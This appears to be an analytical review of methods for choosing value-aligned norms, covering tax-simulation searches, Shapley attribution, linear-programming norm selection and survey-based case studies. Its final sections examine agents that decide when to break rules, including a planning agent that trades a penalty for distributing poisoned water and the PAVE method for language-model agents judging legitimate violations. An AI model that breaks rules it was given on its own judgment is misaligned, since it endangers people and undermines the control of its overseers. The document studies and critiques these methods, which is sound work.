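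The four norms have twelve adjustable numbers between them. Montes and Sierra say that the model is not meant to represent real tax policy.

They chose equality and fairness as the two values. For equality, they use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

For fairness, they take the view that evaders should be punished, and so should end up poor:

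fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

Fairness ranges from -1, when none of the ten evaders are in the poorest fifth, to 1, when all of them are. To promote both values together, Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores. When both scores are negative, they make the product negative so that failing on both values does not count as a success.

Montes and Sierra then use a genetic algorithm to search for the twelve numbers that give the best alignment. The algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by repeated selection and recombination. It starts with 100 random normative systems and estimates the alignment of each. To choose a parent, it draws two systems at random and keeps the better one. It then blends the numbers of two parents to produce new systems, and keeps the five best systems of each generation unchanged. The method doesn't need a formula for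 how alignment changes with each tax rate, which would be hard to derive, but simulating 500 paths of ten steps for each of 100 candidates takes 500,000 steps per generation. Montes and Sierra warned in 2021 that even a fairly small number of norms can make the search require too much computation.

### What the best norms did

Montes and Sierra ran the search for equality, for fairness and for the product of the two, and later for a compromise between the values. The table gives the norms they found and each system's scores. Tax rates and shares are listed from the poorest fifth to the richest, and "no regulation" means no taxes, detection or fines.

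| Norms tuned for | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Detection | Fine | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0% | 0% | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 |
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
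| Product of both | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Compromise | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms tuned for equality tax everyone at similar rates and return the money in fairly even shares. Rich agents therefore pay far more in absolute terms. Leaving evasion aside, average wealth in the first step rises from about 10 to 23 in the poorest fifth and falls from about 90 to 76 in the richest fifth. After ten steps, the Gini index has dropped from about 0.33 to 0.025.

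These norms do much less about evasion. The fairness score of -0.28 means that, on average, only 36% of the evaders finish in the poorest fifth. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest members of society, since they receive their share of the fund while often paying nothing into it. Ten rich agents out of 200 barely affect the Gini index, and therefore the equality score. Montes and Sierra remarked in 2021 that this result goes against any ordinary sense of what a fair tax code should produce.

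The norms tuned for fairness put about 96% of the evaders in the poorest fifth, although their detection rate and fine are close to those of the equality norms. Montes and Sierra explain that the norms move large amounts from the upper groups, where undetected evaders gather, to the middle, where most agents are law-abiding. The tax rates also make detection much more damaging. A caught evader in either of the top two fifths owes 66% or 72% of its wealth in tax, and the fine brings the total above 100%, whether it is a percentage of wealth or of the tax due. The evader loses everything and drops into the poorest fifth, which receives only 2% of the fund, so it has little chance of recovering. With a detection rate of 45%, an evader has about a 0.3% chance of escaping detection for all ten steps.

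Law-abiding agents suffer from this too. The poorest fifth always has 40 members, so at least 30 of them are honest, and they receive the same 2% as the evaders. Montes and Sierra report that the fairness norms impoverish many law-abiding citizens and leave most of them in the lower half of the wealth range. Many people would hesitate to call such a system fair, but the fairness score depends only on where the evaders finish, so the search did not penalize harm to honest agents. A designer could add such a penalty, but only after anticipating the problem or noticing it in the results.

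The best score for the product, 0.66, is much lower than 0.95 and 0.93 partly because multiplying two scores between 0 and 1 gives a number smaller than either. A society that scored 0.81 on both values would also get about 0.66. The norms tuned for the product rely on a higher fine, which affects only evaders, and reduce equality less than Montes and Sierra's figures might suggest. They still give the poorest fifth only 2% of the fund, as before.

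Montes and Sierra call all these systems optimal, although the search does not guarantee this. It stops as soon as a system scores above 0.9, after 50 rounds without improvement, or after 500 rounds in total. The equality and fairness norms both passed 0.9, so the search stopped there. Better norms may exist, and quite different tax rates might have scored just as well. There may therefore be no particular reason for individual rates, such as the equality norms' 35% tax on the fourth fifth and 27% on the richest. The other two searches never reached 0.9, so they must have ended at one of the other limits.

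### How much each norm contributes

A list of twelve numbers does not show which norms are responsible for a high score. To find out, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a measure from the theory of cooperative games that divides the gains of a team among its members. The word "value" here has nothing to do with moral values. They treat the norms as a team and introduce them one at a time, in every possible order:

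Shapley value of a norm = average, over all orders, of the change in alignment when that norm joins those already in force

Four norms can be added to a system in 24 orders, but the calculation for each norm requires only eight comparisons between a system with the norm and the same system without it.

Montes and Sierra "remove" a norm by resetting its numbers to a baseline that leaves everybody's wealth unchanged, because each step of the simulation still needs a tax rate and a rule for sharing the fund. The baseline has no taxes, equal shares of the fund, no detection and no fines. The Shapley values of all the norms add up to the full system's alignment minus the baseline's, which for equality is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61.

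| Norm | When tuned for equality | When tuned for fairness | When tuned for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

For fairness, redistribution matters about as much as detection and fines, which supports the explanation that the norms work partly by sending money to the middle groups. For equality, collection accounts for nearly all of the effect. Montes and Sierra conclude that inequality shrinks when the authorities collect the taxes, before they pay anything back.

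That conclusion depends on the baseline. A tax at the same rate for everyone narrows the gaps in absolute terms but leaves the Gini index unchanged, because the index measures gaps relative to average wealth. The rates tuned for equality are nearly flat, so collecting the tax barely changes the index. If each agent starts with the average wealth of its fifth and nobody evades, the first round of collection reduces it only from 0.32 to about 0.31, and paying the money back then reduces it to about 0.21. Redistribution's Shapley value is only 0.03 because it measures how much the tuned shares improve on the baseline, which is already an equal split. The value would have been much higher if the baseline had returned the money in proportion to wealth. Montes and Sierra have no general procedure for choosing a baseline, and say that they could rely on intuition here only because the example is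 simple.

A norm can also have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the score. Suppose a system with two possible norms, *A* and *B*, scores 0 with neither, -0.2 with *A* alone, 0.3 with *B* alone and 0.5 with both. Adding *A* first lowers the score by 0.2 and adding it second raises the score by 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet removing *A* when both norms are in force would reduce the score from 0.5 to 0.3. Montes and Sierra prove that a norm with a Shapley value of zero is certain to have no effect only if the system is monotone, which means that adding a norm never lowers the score, whatever other norms are in force. They tested all combinations and found that the equality norms were monotone, while the fairness norms and those tuned for the product were not.

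So the zero for collection in the last column does not show that the society could do without taxes. It is probably due partly to how the product combines the two values. When fairness is negative, an increase in equality makes the product more negative. In the first table, for example, the equality norms improve equality from 0.34 to 0.95 and fairness from -0.59 to -0.28 compared with no regulation, but the product falls from -0.22 to -0.26. A measure that falls when both values improve is a poor guide in that range, although the search eventually reached systems where both scores are positive and the problem does not arise. The zero may also be slightly wrong, because the figures in that column add up to 0.83, whereas Montes and Sierra report a total of 0.88.

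### Compatibility between values

Values can support each other under one set of norms and conflict under another. Montes and Sierra call values compatible to degree *d* under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least *d*. The highest such degree is the norms' lowest alignment with any of the values. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree -0.28 under the equality norms, 0.60 under the fairness norms and 0.71 under the norms tuned for the product.

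Pursuing fairness also produces a good deal of equality, because moving wealth away from the top groups narrows the distribution, but pursuing equality leaves fairness negative. Since the degree depends on final scores, not improvement, it does not show that the equality norms did better on fairness than no regulation. A designer who wants to know whether promoting one value reduces another has to compare both figures with the baseline.

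Montes and Sierra also searched for the system with the highest degree of compatibility, meaning the one whose lowest score is as high as possible. This is the compromise in the first table, which scores 0.74 on both values. These scores correspond to a Gini index of 0.13, with 87% of the evaders in the poorest fifth. Under this target, a high score on one value cannot offset a low score on another. The target also avoids the fault in the product, because a system that improves on both values always has a higher minimum.

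The compromise is less attractive than its two equal scores make it look. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, society splits into two clusters, one above a wealth of 50 and the other below it, with all the evaders in the lower one. Each cluster is narrow, so the Gini index is low, but a person who cares about equality might object to a society with two classes. The system also has the highest fine, yet it scores lower on fairness than the norms tuned for the product. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the gain over those norms, from 0.71 to 0.74, is not much of an improvement. A difference this small could be due to sampling error.

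The score is also an average over many runs, so it does not guarantee a balance in any one of them. Suppose half of the runs end with 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and the other half with the reverse. Both values would average 0.5, so they would be compatible to degree 0.5, although no run served both. Montes and Sierra note that taking the lowest average score is different from averaging the lowest score from each run. A designer who needs both values to hold every time would have to use the second method.

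### Several values held by different groups

In the tax society, one examiner decides which values count. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) extends the example to groups that want different things. The government wants equality. The poorest fifth wants a low tax rate for itself, the middle fifth wants fairness as defined above, the second-richest fifth wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, and the richest fifth wants the largest possible share of total wealth. Riad and colleagues gave the second-poorest fifth no values of its own so they could see how other groups' values affect it.

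Their system, NOVA, treats each value as a separate objective instead of merging them into one score. It searches for the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. The designer can then see the trade-offs before choosing between competing values. Riad and colleagues compared four evolutionary algorithms over 30 runs each. NSGA-II did best with two values, although two others were statistically tied with it on one of the two quality measures. MOEA/DD was the best overall with five values, so an algorithm that works well for two values may be a poor choice for more.

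The agents then vote for one solution from the front. For two values, the winning system scored 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, which would beat the compromise that Montes and Sierra found, but the two results are not comparable. Riad and colleagues adopt the same limits on the norms, but their reported solution has a detection rate of 92%, above the 50% limit, and shares of the fund that add up to 276% instead of 100%. Even if a later step rescaled the shares, the high detection rate would still make evaders much easier to punish. In the solution for five values, the fourth group's gain is 105% of the entire fund, which should be impossible.

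A more basic problem is that the agents' values play no part in the vote. Each agent picks one norm at random to prioritise, then votes for the solution with the highest numbers for that norm. An agent that picks taxation therefore votes for a high tax on its own group. In the solution chosen for five values, the poorest fifth wanted a low tax rate but pays 71%, more than any other group. Showing people the trade-offs and letting them choose is still a sound idea, but this experiment does not show that it serves their values.

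NOVA also needs information that the original method does not. In an earlier version of the paper, Riad and colleagues assume that a regulator knows every group's values and gives them equal priority, and that these values are fixed in advance and never change. The host of an open system would have to ask the agents what they value and trust the answers.

### When agents respond to the norms

The agents in Montes and Sierra's tax society don't make any decisions. Evaders always evade and the other agents never do, no matter how harsh the penalty or how high the tax. Montes and Sierra expect that the best norms would depend on how agents reason.

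The change could be large. Under the fairness norms, an agent in the richest fifth with a wealth of 100 loses 66 if it pays its tax. If it evades, it has a 45% chance of being caught and losing all 100, so its expected loss is 45. An agent that considers only the next payment would therefore evade. One that looks further ahead might still pay, because a caught evader falls into the poorest fifth and tends to stay there. But the chance of being caught never exceeds 50% in this model, and an evader can lose at most all its wealth, so the expected immediate loss from evading is never more than half of that wealth. The fairness norms, the norms tuned for the product and the compromise all contain tax rates above 50%, at which evading has a smaller expected immediate loss than paying. The search selected these norms for punishing ten evaders, but they could give dozens of honest agents a reason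 to evade too.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI Economist, a 2022 system in which simulated taxpayers adapt to the tax schedule. They learn to maximise what they keep after tax, while a planner learns a schedule that maximises social welfare. Training is unstable because each side's problem changes whenever the other changes its behaviour, so the designers let the taxpayers practise with random taxes before the planner begins to learn. In a simple economy with a known best tax schedule, the planner found that schedule to within statistical noise. In a richer economy, highly skilled taxpayers learned to avoid tax by shifting their income over time, a response that a simulation with fixed evaders could not have produced. The survey adds that the results depend on how the designers define welfare and on the taxpayers being limited to the actions in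 the model.

*LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models as the taxpayers. The planner announces a tax schedule, the simulated workers read about past events and decide how much to work, and the planner then adjusts the schedule to try to increase welfare. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and the followers respond to it. A designer could use the same arrangement with the alignment formula, since the formula only needs the final states, not how the agents reached them. The score would be unreliable, however, if the model of how agents respond were inaccurate.

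Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, built a more detailed simulation, with agent profiles based on data about the people of Barcelona. Each agent has needs such as food, shelter and friendship, which become more urgent over time. It scores every available action by how far it would satisfy each need, weighted by the need's urgency and importance, and takes the action with the highest total. The simulated policies include a minimum income of 735 euros a month and fines for people who sleep on the street. The researchers compared policies that Barcelona had in force or that parliament was debating, rather than searching for the best one. They found that policies that discriminate against the poor were linked to greater wealth inequality.

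This makes the agents more realistic, but the designer has to supply much more information. Aguilera and colleagues had to specify how fast each need grows and how well each action satisfies it for employed, unemployed, retired and homeless people separately, and then adjust these numbers in preliminary trials. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) describes a plan to include the agents' values as well, in a simulation of homelessness policy that the researchers are developing with non-profit organisations and other experts. The designer would then have to model value-based reasoning after all, though only inside the simulation.

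## Choosing norms by the values they are judged to support

Legislators often have no reliable simulation of the society they regulate, but they usually have a list of proposals and some opinions about what each one is good for. A group of researchers based mainly in Barcelona developed a way to choose norms using this kind of information. The designer lists candidate norms and states which values each one supports, and a program selects the best set. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) first set out the problem in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*. They had in mind public consultations such as Madrid's participation website, which then hosted more than two thousand proposals.

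### Which norms can stand together

Some of the rules on such a list will conflict or overlap. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues describe three relations between norms, using border control at an airport as their example:

- Exclusivity. Two norms are exclusive if they cannot both be in force. An airport cannot let all passengers simply cross the border and also oblige them to register their passports.
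- Substitutability. Two norms are substitutable if either would do the same job. Registering passports and making passengers fill in a form with their passport details both show who is crossing.
- Generalisation. One norm generalises another if it covers the same cases and more. An obligation on all passengers to fill in the form generalises an obligation on visitors and another on locals.

A set of norms is sound if no two of its norms are exclusive or substitutable, no norm in it generalises another, and it does not contain all the narrower norms directly under any one general norm.

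The program relies on the designer to record these relations correctly. With the five norms in the airport example, four sound sets tie for the largest size. Two of these make little sense because they let every passenger cross without doing anything, yet oblige either locals or visitors to fill in a form. The program accepts them because the researchers recorded a conflict between free crossing and the general form, but not between free crossing and the two narrower versions. They added the missing conflicts in a later version of the example. A list of 1,000 norms has 499,500 pairs, so a designer can easily miss a conflict.

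### The linear program

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues added moral values to norm selection in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (2018). The designer gives each norm a support rate for each value, from -1 (the norm totally demotes the value) to 1 (the norm totally promotes it). For instance, a norm that people wear dark clothes at a funeral promotes respect. The designer also ranks the values, estimates the cost of each norm and sets a budget.

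The program turns the ranking into numbers. The utility of a value is a small positive number plus the utilities of the values immediately below it, so a preferred value always has a higher utility. The utility of a norm is then a weighted sum:

utility of a norm = sum over all values of (support rate × utility of the value)

Serramia and colleagues draw the small numbers at random to avoid ties. If the designer ranks two values equally or does not compare them, the random draw determines which counts for more, so two runs with the same inputs may select different norms.

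A linear program maximises a weighted sum while keeping other sums within limits. Here the variable *xᵢ* is 1 if the program selects norm *i* and 0 if it does not, and the program maximises

*w*₁ × representation + *w*₂ × (1 − cost ÷ budget) + *w*₃ × value support

The three weights add up to 1. Representation measures how many of the candidates the set covers, counting the narrower norms that a general one includes. Value support is the total utility of the selected norms, divided by the total for all candidates. The cost term is 0 for an empty set, so the program gets no credit for saving money by doing nothing. The constraints are:

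- *xᵢ* + *xⱼ* ≤ 1 for every exclusive pair, every substitutable pair, and every norm paired with one that generalises it;
- for each general norm, the number of selected norms directly under it must be smaller than the number available;
- the total cost of the selected norms must not exceed the budget.

The problem is NP-hard, so solving times can grow very quickly, but commercial software handles realistic sizes well. Serramia and colleagues generated 27,000 problems without values. The hardest kinds took about 1.6 seconds on average with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. In another experiment, adding randomly assigned values raised the median time for 5,000 norms from 199 to 227 seconds. For comparison, a French website that lets citizens propose legislation had collected 1,411 proposals over 11 consultations by November 2017.

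### A selection worked by hand

Suppose an airport has four candidate norms. One permits everyone to cross the border freely. The other three each impose one requirement on everyone: showing a passport, passing a security check or filling in a customs form. Free crossing can't be combined with any of these checks, but the checks can be combined with one another, so the choice is between free crossing alone and all three checks together. Free crossing promotes free movement, the checks promote safety, and society ranks free movement first.

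If every small number is 1, safety has a utility of 1 and free movement has a utility of 1 + 1 = 2. The table compares three ways of scoring the two sets. The last row uses a method from 2020, explained below.

| Scoring | Free crossing | Three checks | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, counting only promotion | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Three checks |
| 2018 method, counting demotion too | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 × (1 − 2) = -3 | Free crossing |
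| 2020 method | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Free crossing |

In the first row, the less important value wins because more norms support it. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, used a seven-norm version of this example to criticise the 2018 method. The criticism is a little unfair, because the 2018 paper gave its border norms negative as well as positive support rates. Free crossing totally demoted safety and each check totally demoted free movement, and with those rates free crossing wins.

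The objection still holds when the lesser norms do not harm the preferred value. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call these "mediocre norms" in *Value-aligned AI*. Each has a small positive utility, and enough of them can displace a norm that promotes the most important value.

Counting demotion also exposes a fault in the 2018 objective. The utilities of the four candidates add up to 1 − 3 = −2, and dividing by a negative total reverses the order of the scores. Free crossing would get −0.5 and the three checks together 1.5, so the program would choose the checks. Dividing by a positive constant would keep the scores in the right order.

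### Ranking sets of norms without support rates

The 2020 method asks the designer only whether each norm promotes a value, not by how much. It then turns the ranking of values into a ranking of norm sets in three steps:

1. Group the norms by the value they support, and rank the groups in the same order as the values. In the example, the group containing only free crossing comes above the group of three checks.
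2. Rank the individual norms. For each norm, count how many of the top-ranked groups it belongs to, then how many of the second-ranked groups, and so on. The first difference between two norms decides which is better. Free crossing has the counts (1, 0) and each check has (0, 1), so free crossing ranks first and the checks tie.
3. Rank every possible set in a similar way, by counting how many first-ranked norms it contains, then how many second-ranked norms, and so on. Free crossing alone gives (1, 0) and the three checks give (0, 3), so free crossing wins.

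The rule in the second step, called lex-cel, comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine preferences. Its inventors proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, one of which is that the items' names don't affect the ranking. *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) describes lex-cel as central to research on ranking individuals by the groups they belong to. Serramia and colleagues devised the third step themselves and called it anti-lex-cel.

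A hundred norms can form about 10³⁰ sets, too many to rank one by one. Serramia and colleagues therefore give each norm a weight equal to 1 plus the total weight of all lower-ranked norms, and prove that maximising the total weight selects the same set as the full ranking. In the example, each check weighs 1 and free crossing weighs 3 + 1 = 4. These weights follow from the ranking, so the designer does not have to estimate them. But they can become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent exactly. With ten ranks of 100 norms each, a top-ranked norm weighs 101⁹, or about 10¹⁸. A program can avoid such large weights by optimising one rank at a time.

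This method gives the top value absolute priority. A single norm that slightly promotes free movement outweighs any number of norms that greatly promote safety. People who say that free movement matters more may not mean to give it that much priority. If society ranks the two values equally, all four norms weigh 1 and the three checks are chosen because there are more of them. Anyone who favored safety could then give it more weight by splitting one check into several.

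The method can also miss morally important differences between norms. In the seven-norm version, travellers may show either an ID card or a passport, and the customs form may be required of everyone, only foreigners or only locals. Serramia and colleagues name two sets as best for a society that puts safety first, and both require the form of everyone. Under their definitions, however, six sets tie for best, including two that require only foreigners to fill in the form. A designer who objects to that would have to add a value such as equal treatment.

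The 2020 paper leaves demotion for later work. The doctoral thesis *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) extends the method with labels for how strongly a norm promotes or demotes a value, so the designer can make finer distinctions without estimating a number.

### Judging a norm by the action it regulates

In these versions, the designer states how a norm relates to a value but does not have to explain why. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) derives that relation from a principle in the ethics literature. If an action is good by the standard of some value, a norm that obliges or permits it promotes the value, and a norm that prohibits it demotes the value.

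The designer therefore judges actions instead of norms. For each value, *a* is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and *b* is how praiseworthy it is not to perform it. Both range from -1 to 1, and they cannot both be positive or both be negative. The degree to which a norm promotes the value is then:

- (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2 for an obligation;
- λ × (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2 for a permission, where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1;
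- −(*a* − *b*) ÷ 2 for a prohibition.

In the example, agents find rubbish on their way somewhere. The two values are civility (weight 2) and timeliness (weight 1), and λ is 1. Each cell in the middle columns gives *a*, *b* and the resulting degree of promotion.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblige agents to clean up rubbish in their way | 0.8, 0 → 0.4 | -0.5, 0.5 → -0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
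| Oblige agents to clean up all the rubbish they see | 1, 0 → 0.5 | -1, 1 → -1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Permit agents to kick rubbish out of their way | -1, 1 → -1 | 1, -1 → 1 | 2 × (-1) + 1 = -1 |

No two of these norms are compatible, so the program selects only the first. If the two values had equal weights, the scores would be -0.1, -0.5 and 0, and there would be no reason to select any of them.

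Judging the performance and the omission of an action separately allows for actions that are good to do but not wrong to leave undone, such as giving to charity, which philosophers call supererogatory. Under the 2023 formula, however, an obligation to perform a praiseworthy action always scores at least as high as a permission, so the program may make charity compulsory. Serramia Amoros's earlier formula, in the thesis, multiplies the score of such an obligation by −*b*, which reduces it to zero if leaving the action undone is harmless. With this formula, the program in the thesis's version of the rubbish example permits agents to take rubbish to a bin and prohibits them from throwing it aside. If timeliness is ranked first, the program obliges them to throw the rubbish aside, even though it may hit somebody.

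Serramia Amoros also tested how long the ethics-based selection takes. Most of 10,000 generated problems with 500 norms took less than a second, and easy problems with 5,000 norms took less than ten seconds. In the hardest group, a quarter of all pairs of norms were related, half of those by exclusivity. With more than 3,000 norms, these problems exceeded the one-hour limit.

### A case study with survey data

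Serramia and colleagues applied the 2023 method to answers from the 2017 European Values Study. The candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. The two values are religion and permissiveness. They weighted religion by the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and permissiveness by the share who did not. They then used each group's answers to judge each action by the corresponding value.

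| Country | Religion important | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce | Selected norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Czech Republic | 22% | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |
| Albania | 72% | -0.62 | -0.29 | Prohibit both |

Serramia and colleagues conclude that ranking values is not enough, because people also interpret the values differently. Religious Swedes judged both actions more favourably than non-religious Albanians did.

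However, the values have very little effect on the result. The calculation multiplies each group's average answer by its share of respondents and adds the products, which gives the average answer of all respondents. The program therefore permits whatever the average respondent approves of, and any other way of dividing people into two groups would have led to the same norms. The question used for adoption also asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, rather than whether the law should let them adopt.

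Serramia and colleagues present the case only as an illustration, but it reveals a problem with the method, which counts a ban on adoption by a minority as value-aligned if enough of the majority disapproves of such adoptions. *Value-aligned AI* assumes that the policy maker proposes only norms that are acceptable on their own, so any protection for minorities has to come from which norms are proposed, or from a value such as equal rights with enough weight to prevail.

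### Declared or measured support

Montes and Sierra call the 2018 and 2020 methods implicitly deontological, meaning that the methods evaluate norms without regard to their consequences. They object that the designer enters the values a norm supports "without further justification". Their own method measures that support by outcomes, in line with Sierra and colleagues' assumption that a value's worth depends on the outcomes of the actions aligned with it.

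The 2023 paper partly answers this complaint, since it justifies a norm's support by a judgement of the action. But the designer still declares that judgement. The formula also doesn't depend on whether agents obey, so an obligation to clean up rubbish gets the same score even if everyone ignores it.

"Deontological" is not quite the right word, though, because a support rate can come from a sense of duty, a forecast or an experiment, and the program treats them all alike. Serramia and colleagues call the approach in their 2023 paper "inherently utilitarian", while *Value-aligned AI* says that the quantitative method should not be seen as a strict implementation of consequentialism. The practical difference is whether someone declares or measures a norm's effect on a value.

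Serramia and colleagues could reply that measurement also depends on a declaration. Montes and Sierra had to declare what fairness meant in the tax society, and their simulation could not show whether that definition was good. A legislator who saw how little the poorest fifth received under the fairness norms might have rejected them at once.

They could add that some values concern how people act more than the state that results. Wearing dark clothes at a funeral shows respect, but it is hard to know what a simulation should measure afterwards. A designer could make the simulation record how much respect people had shown, but would then have to specify that wearing dark clothes shows respect.

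Measured scores can also serve as support rates. A designer could simulate each norm separately, enter the results and let the program select the best set. This works only if the norms contribute independently, because the program adds up their separate scores. A fine for tax evasion has no effect without inspections to detect evaders, so simulating the fine alone would show no benefit. The relations in the program cover norms that conflict or overlap, but not norms that work only in combination. The designer could enter the fine and the inspections as a single candidate, but would have to know in advance that the fine depends on the inspections.

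Selection therefore works better for a long list of separately worded proposals, especially if the values concern conduct and nobody has a reliable model of how people will respond. It can often check thousands of norms for conflicts in minutes, without simulating them. Measuring outcomes works better when norms interact, when they contain adjustable numbers, and when people agree on how to measure the value. To choose a tax rate by selection, a designer would have to enter each possible rate as a separate norm and declare how far it promotes equality, which the designer doesn't yet know.

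A designer could also use both methods, first reducing a long list of norms to a few sound sets and then simulating those sets. The designer could then find norms that seemed to support a value but had the opposite effect, and would only have to model agents' responses to the remaining norms.

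## Combining norms with agents that have values of their own

The argument for combining norms with agents that have their own values is that each makes up for the other's main weakness. A designer can declare which values a norm supports or measure its effects, but either way has to choose the norm before knowing every situation in which it will apply. Agents with their own values could help when the norm turns out to be wrong for a particular case. But a host that relies only on agents' values has no protection against agents that lack them.

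*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) classifies agents by how they can handle norms. Norm-unaware agents cannot take norms into account, so something outside them has to regiment their behaviour. Norm-aware agents decide whether to comply by considering their goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also consider which values a norm supports and help create and revise norms.

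### Arguing from values for breaking a rule

Bench-Capon and Modgil argued in 2017 that agents in open systems must be able to break norms for good reasons. They use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a park that bans vehicles to protect visitors. If bollards enforce the ban, they also keep out an ambulance coming for a visitor who has had a heart attack. A designer can prove that the bollards work in every situation in the model, but the proof does not cover situations the designer left out. A fine would let the ambulance in, but it would give the driver a reason to hesitate.

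An agent can only recognise such cases if it knows what the norm is for. Bench-Capon and Modgil use the fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who plays and has no food in winter, to show how values can justify norms. A norm against playing protects life, because anyone who plays risks starving. The norm is likely to collapse unless the society punishes violations, so it adds a second norm against giving food to those who played. This second norm lets a neighbour die, so justifying it requires ranking justice above the neighbour's life. A society that ranks mercy above justice might instead allow its members to help each offender once.

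To decide whether to break a norm, the agent applies the argument scheme to every available action, including the forbidden ones, and compares the resulting arguments by its value order. Suppose a parked car blocks the left-hand lane of a British road. The rule is to drive on the left, which promotes progress and safety. An oncoming car is approaching, and both drivers can still stop safely. The first driver's options are:

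- Continue or slow down. This obeys the rule, but the driver hits the parked car, which demotes the driver's own progress and safety.
- Stop. This also obeys the rule and demotes only the driver's progress.
- Move into the right-hand lane. This breaks the rule. If the oncoming driver stops, only that driver's progress suffers. If not, the cars collide head-on, which demotes progress and safety for both.
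- Mount the pavement. This breaks the rule too, and endangers any pedestrians.

Most drivers should stop. But if nothing is coming, moving to the right puts nobody at risk and is better than stopping or mounting the pavement. The agent therefore works out when to break the rule and which way of breaking it does the least harm.

A driver who ranks progress above safety can use the same method to justify pulling out in front of the oncoming car and hoping that it stops. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore say that designers must give agents an acceptable value order. They suggest deriving one from court decisions, or from fables and parables that teach what a society prefers, and they allow that several orders may be acceptable. This advice helps designers much more than it helps a host, because a host that sees a car cross the line doesn't know which value order led it to do so.

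### Treating a violation as a cost

An agent can also decide whether to break a norm without asking what the norm is for. In the method of Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, the agent generates every plan that achieves at least one of its goals, including plans that break norms. It then chooses a plan with the highest utility:

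utility of a plan = total value of the goals it achieves − total penalties for the norms it violates

In one example, an agent plans earthquake relief. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5. Another requires the agent to stop distributing water for two time units after detecting poison in it, with a penalty of 10.

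Suppose the agent can organise the camp without breaking either norm, but must keep the water flowing to run the hospital. The camp alone is worth 18. Both goals together, minus the penalty, are worth 25 + 18 − 10 = 33, so the agent pursues both and distributes poisoned water to the hospital. The formula represents the patients only through the penalty of 10. An agent that valued their lives would have an argument against this plan whatever the penalty.

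A designer could prevent this by raising the penalty above 25, but would have to foresee the problem. If each penalty matched the harm a violation does in the particular case, weighing penalties and arguing from values would often lead to the same decision. Shams and colleagues instead give each norm a fixed penalty, so their agent can break a rule to reach an important goal, but cannot distinguish a harmless violation of that rule from a disastrous one.

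### Tests for a legitimate violation

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for language-model agents to judge when to break a rule. The name stands for perception, assessment, verdict and emulation. In the first step, the agent records hazards, what other agents are doing and how far away any authority is. In the second, the language model scores five things from 1 to 100: the risk of breaking the rule, how much nearby agents comply, how strongly others would expect compliance, the benefit of a violation, and its legitimacy. The agent then decides whether to comply and acts on its decision, which nearby agents can see.

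The legitimacy score depends on three tests:

- Necessity: obeying the rule would cause real harm.
- Proportionality: the violation is no greater than it needs to be.
- No alternatives: no permitted action would achieve the same result.

If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must obey, however large the benefit or small the risk. A fire that blocks the only escape route passes all three tests, but being 15 minutes late for a meeting fails them. This requirement is an instruction in the prompt, so it is only as reliable as the model's ability to follow instructions. The threshold depends on the agent's described personality and is higher for cautious characters. This makes a simulated crowd more realistic, but few hosts would want a real agent to be freer to break rules because its owner described it as a risk-taker.

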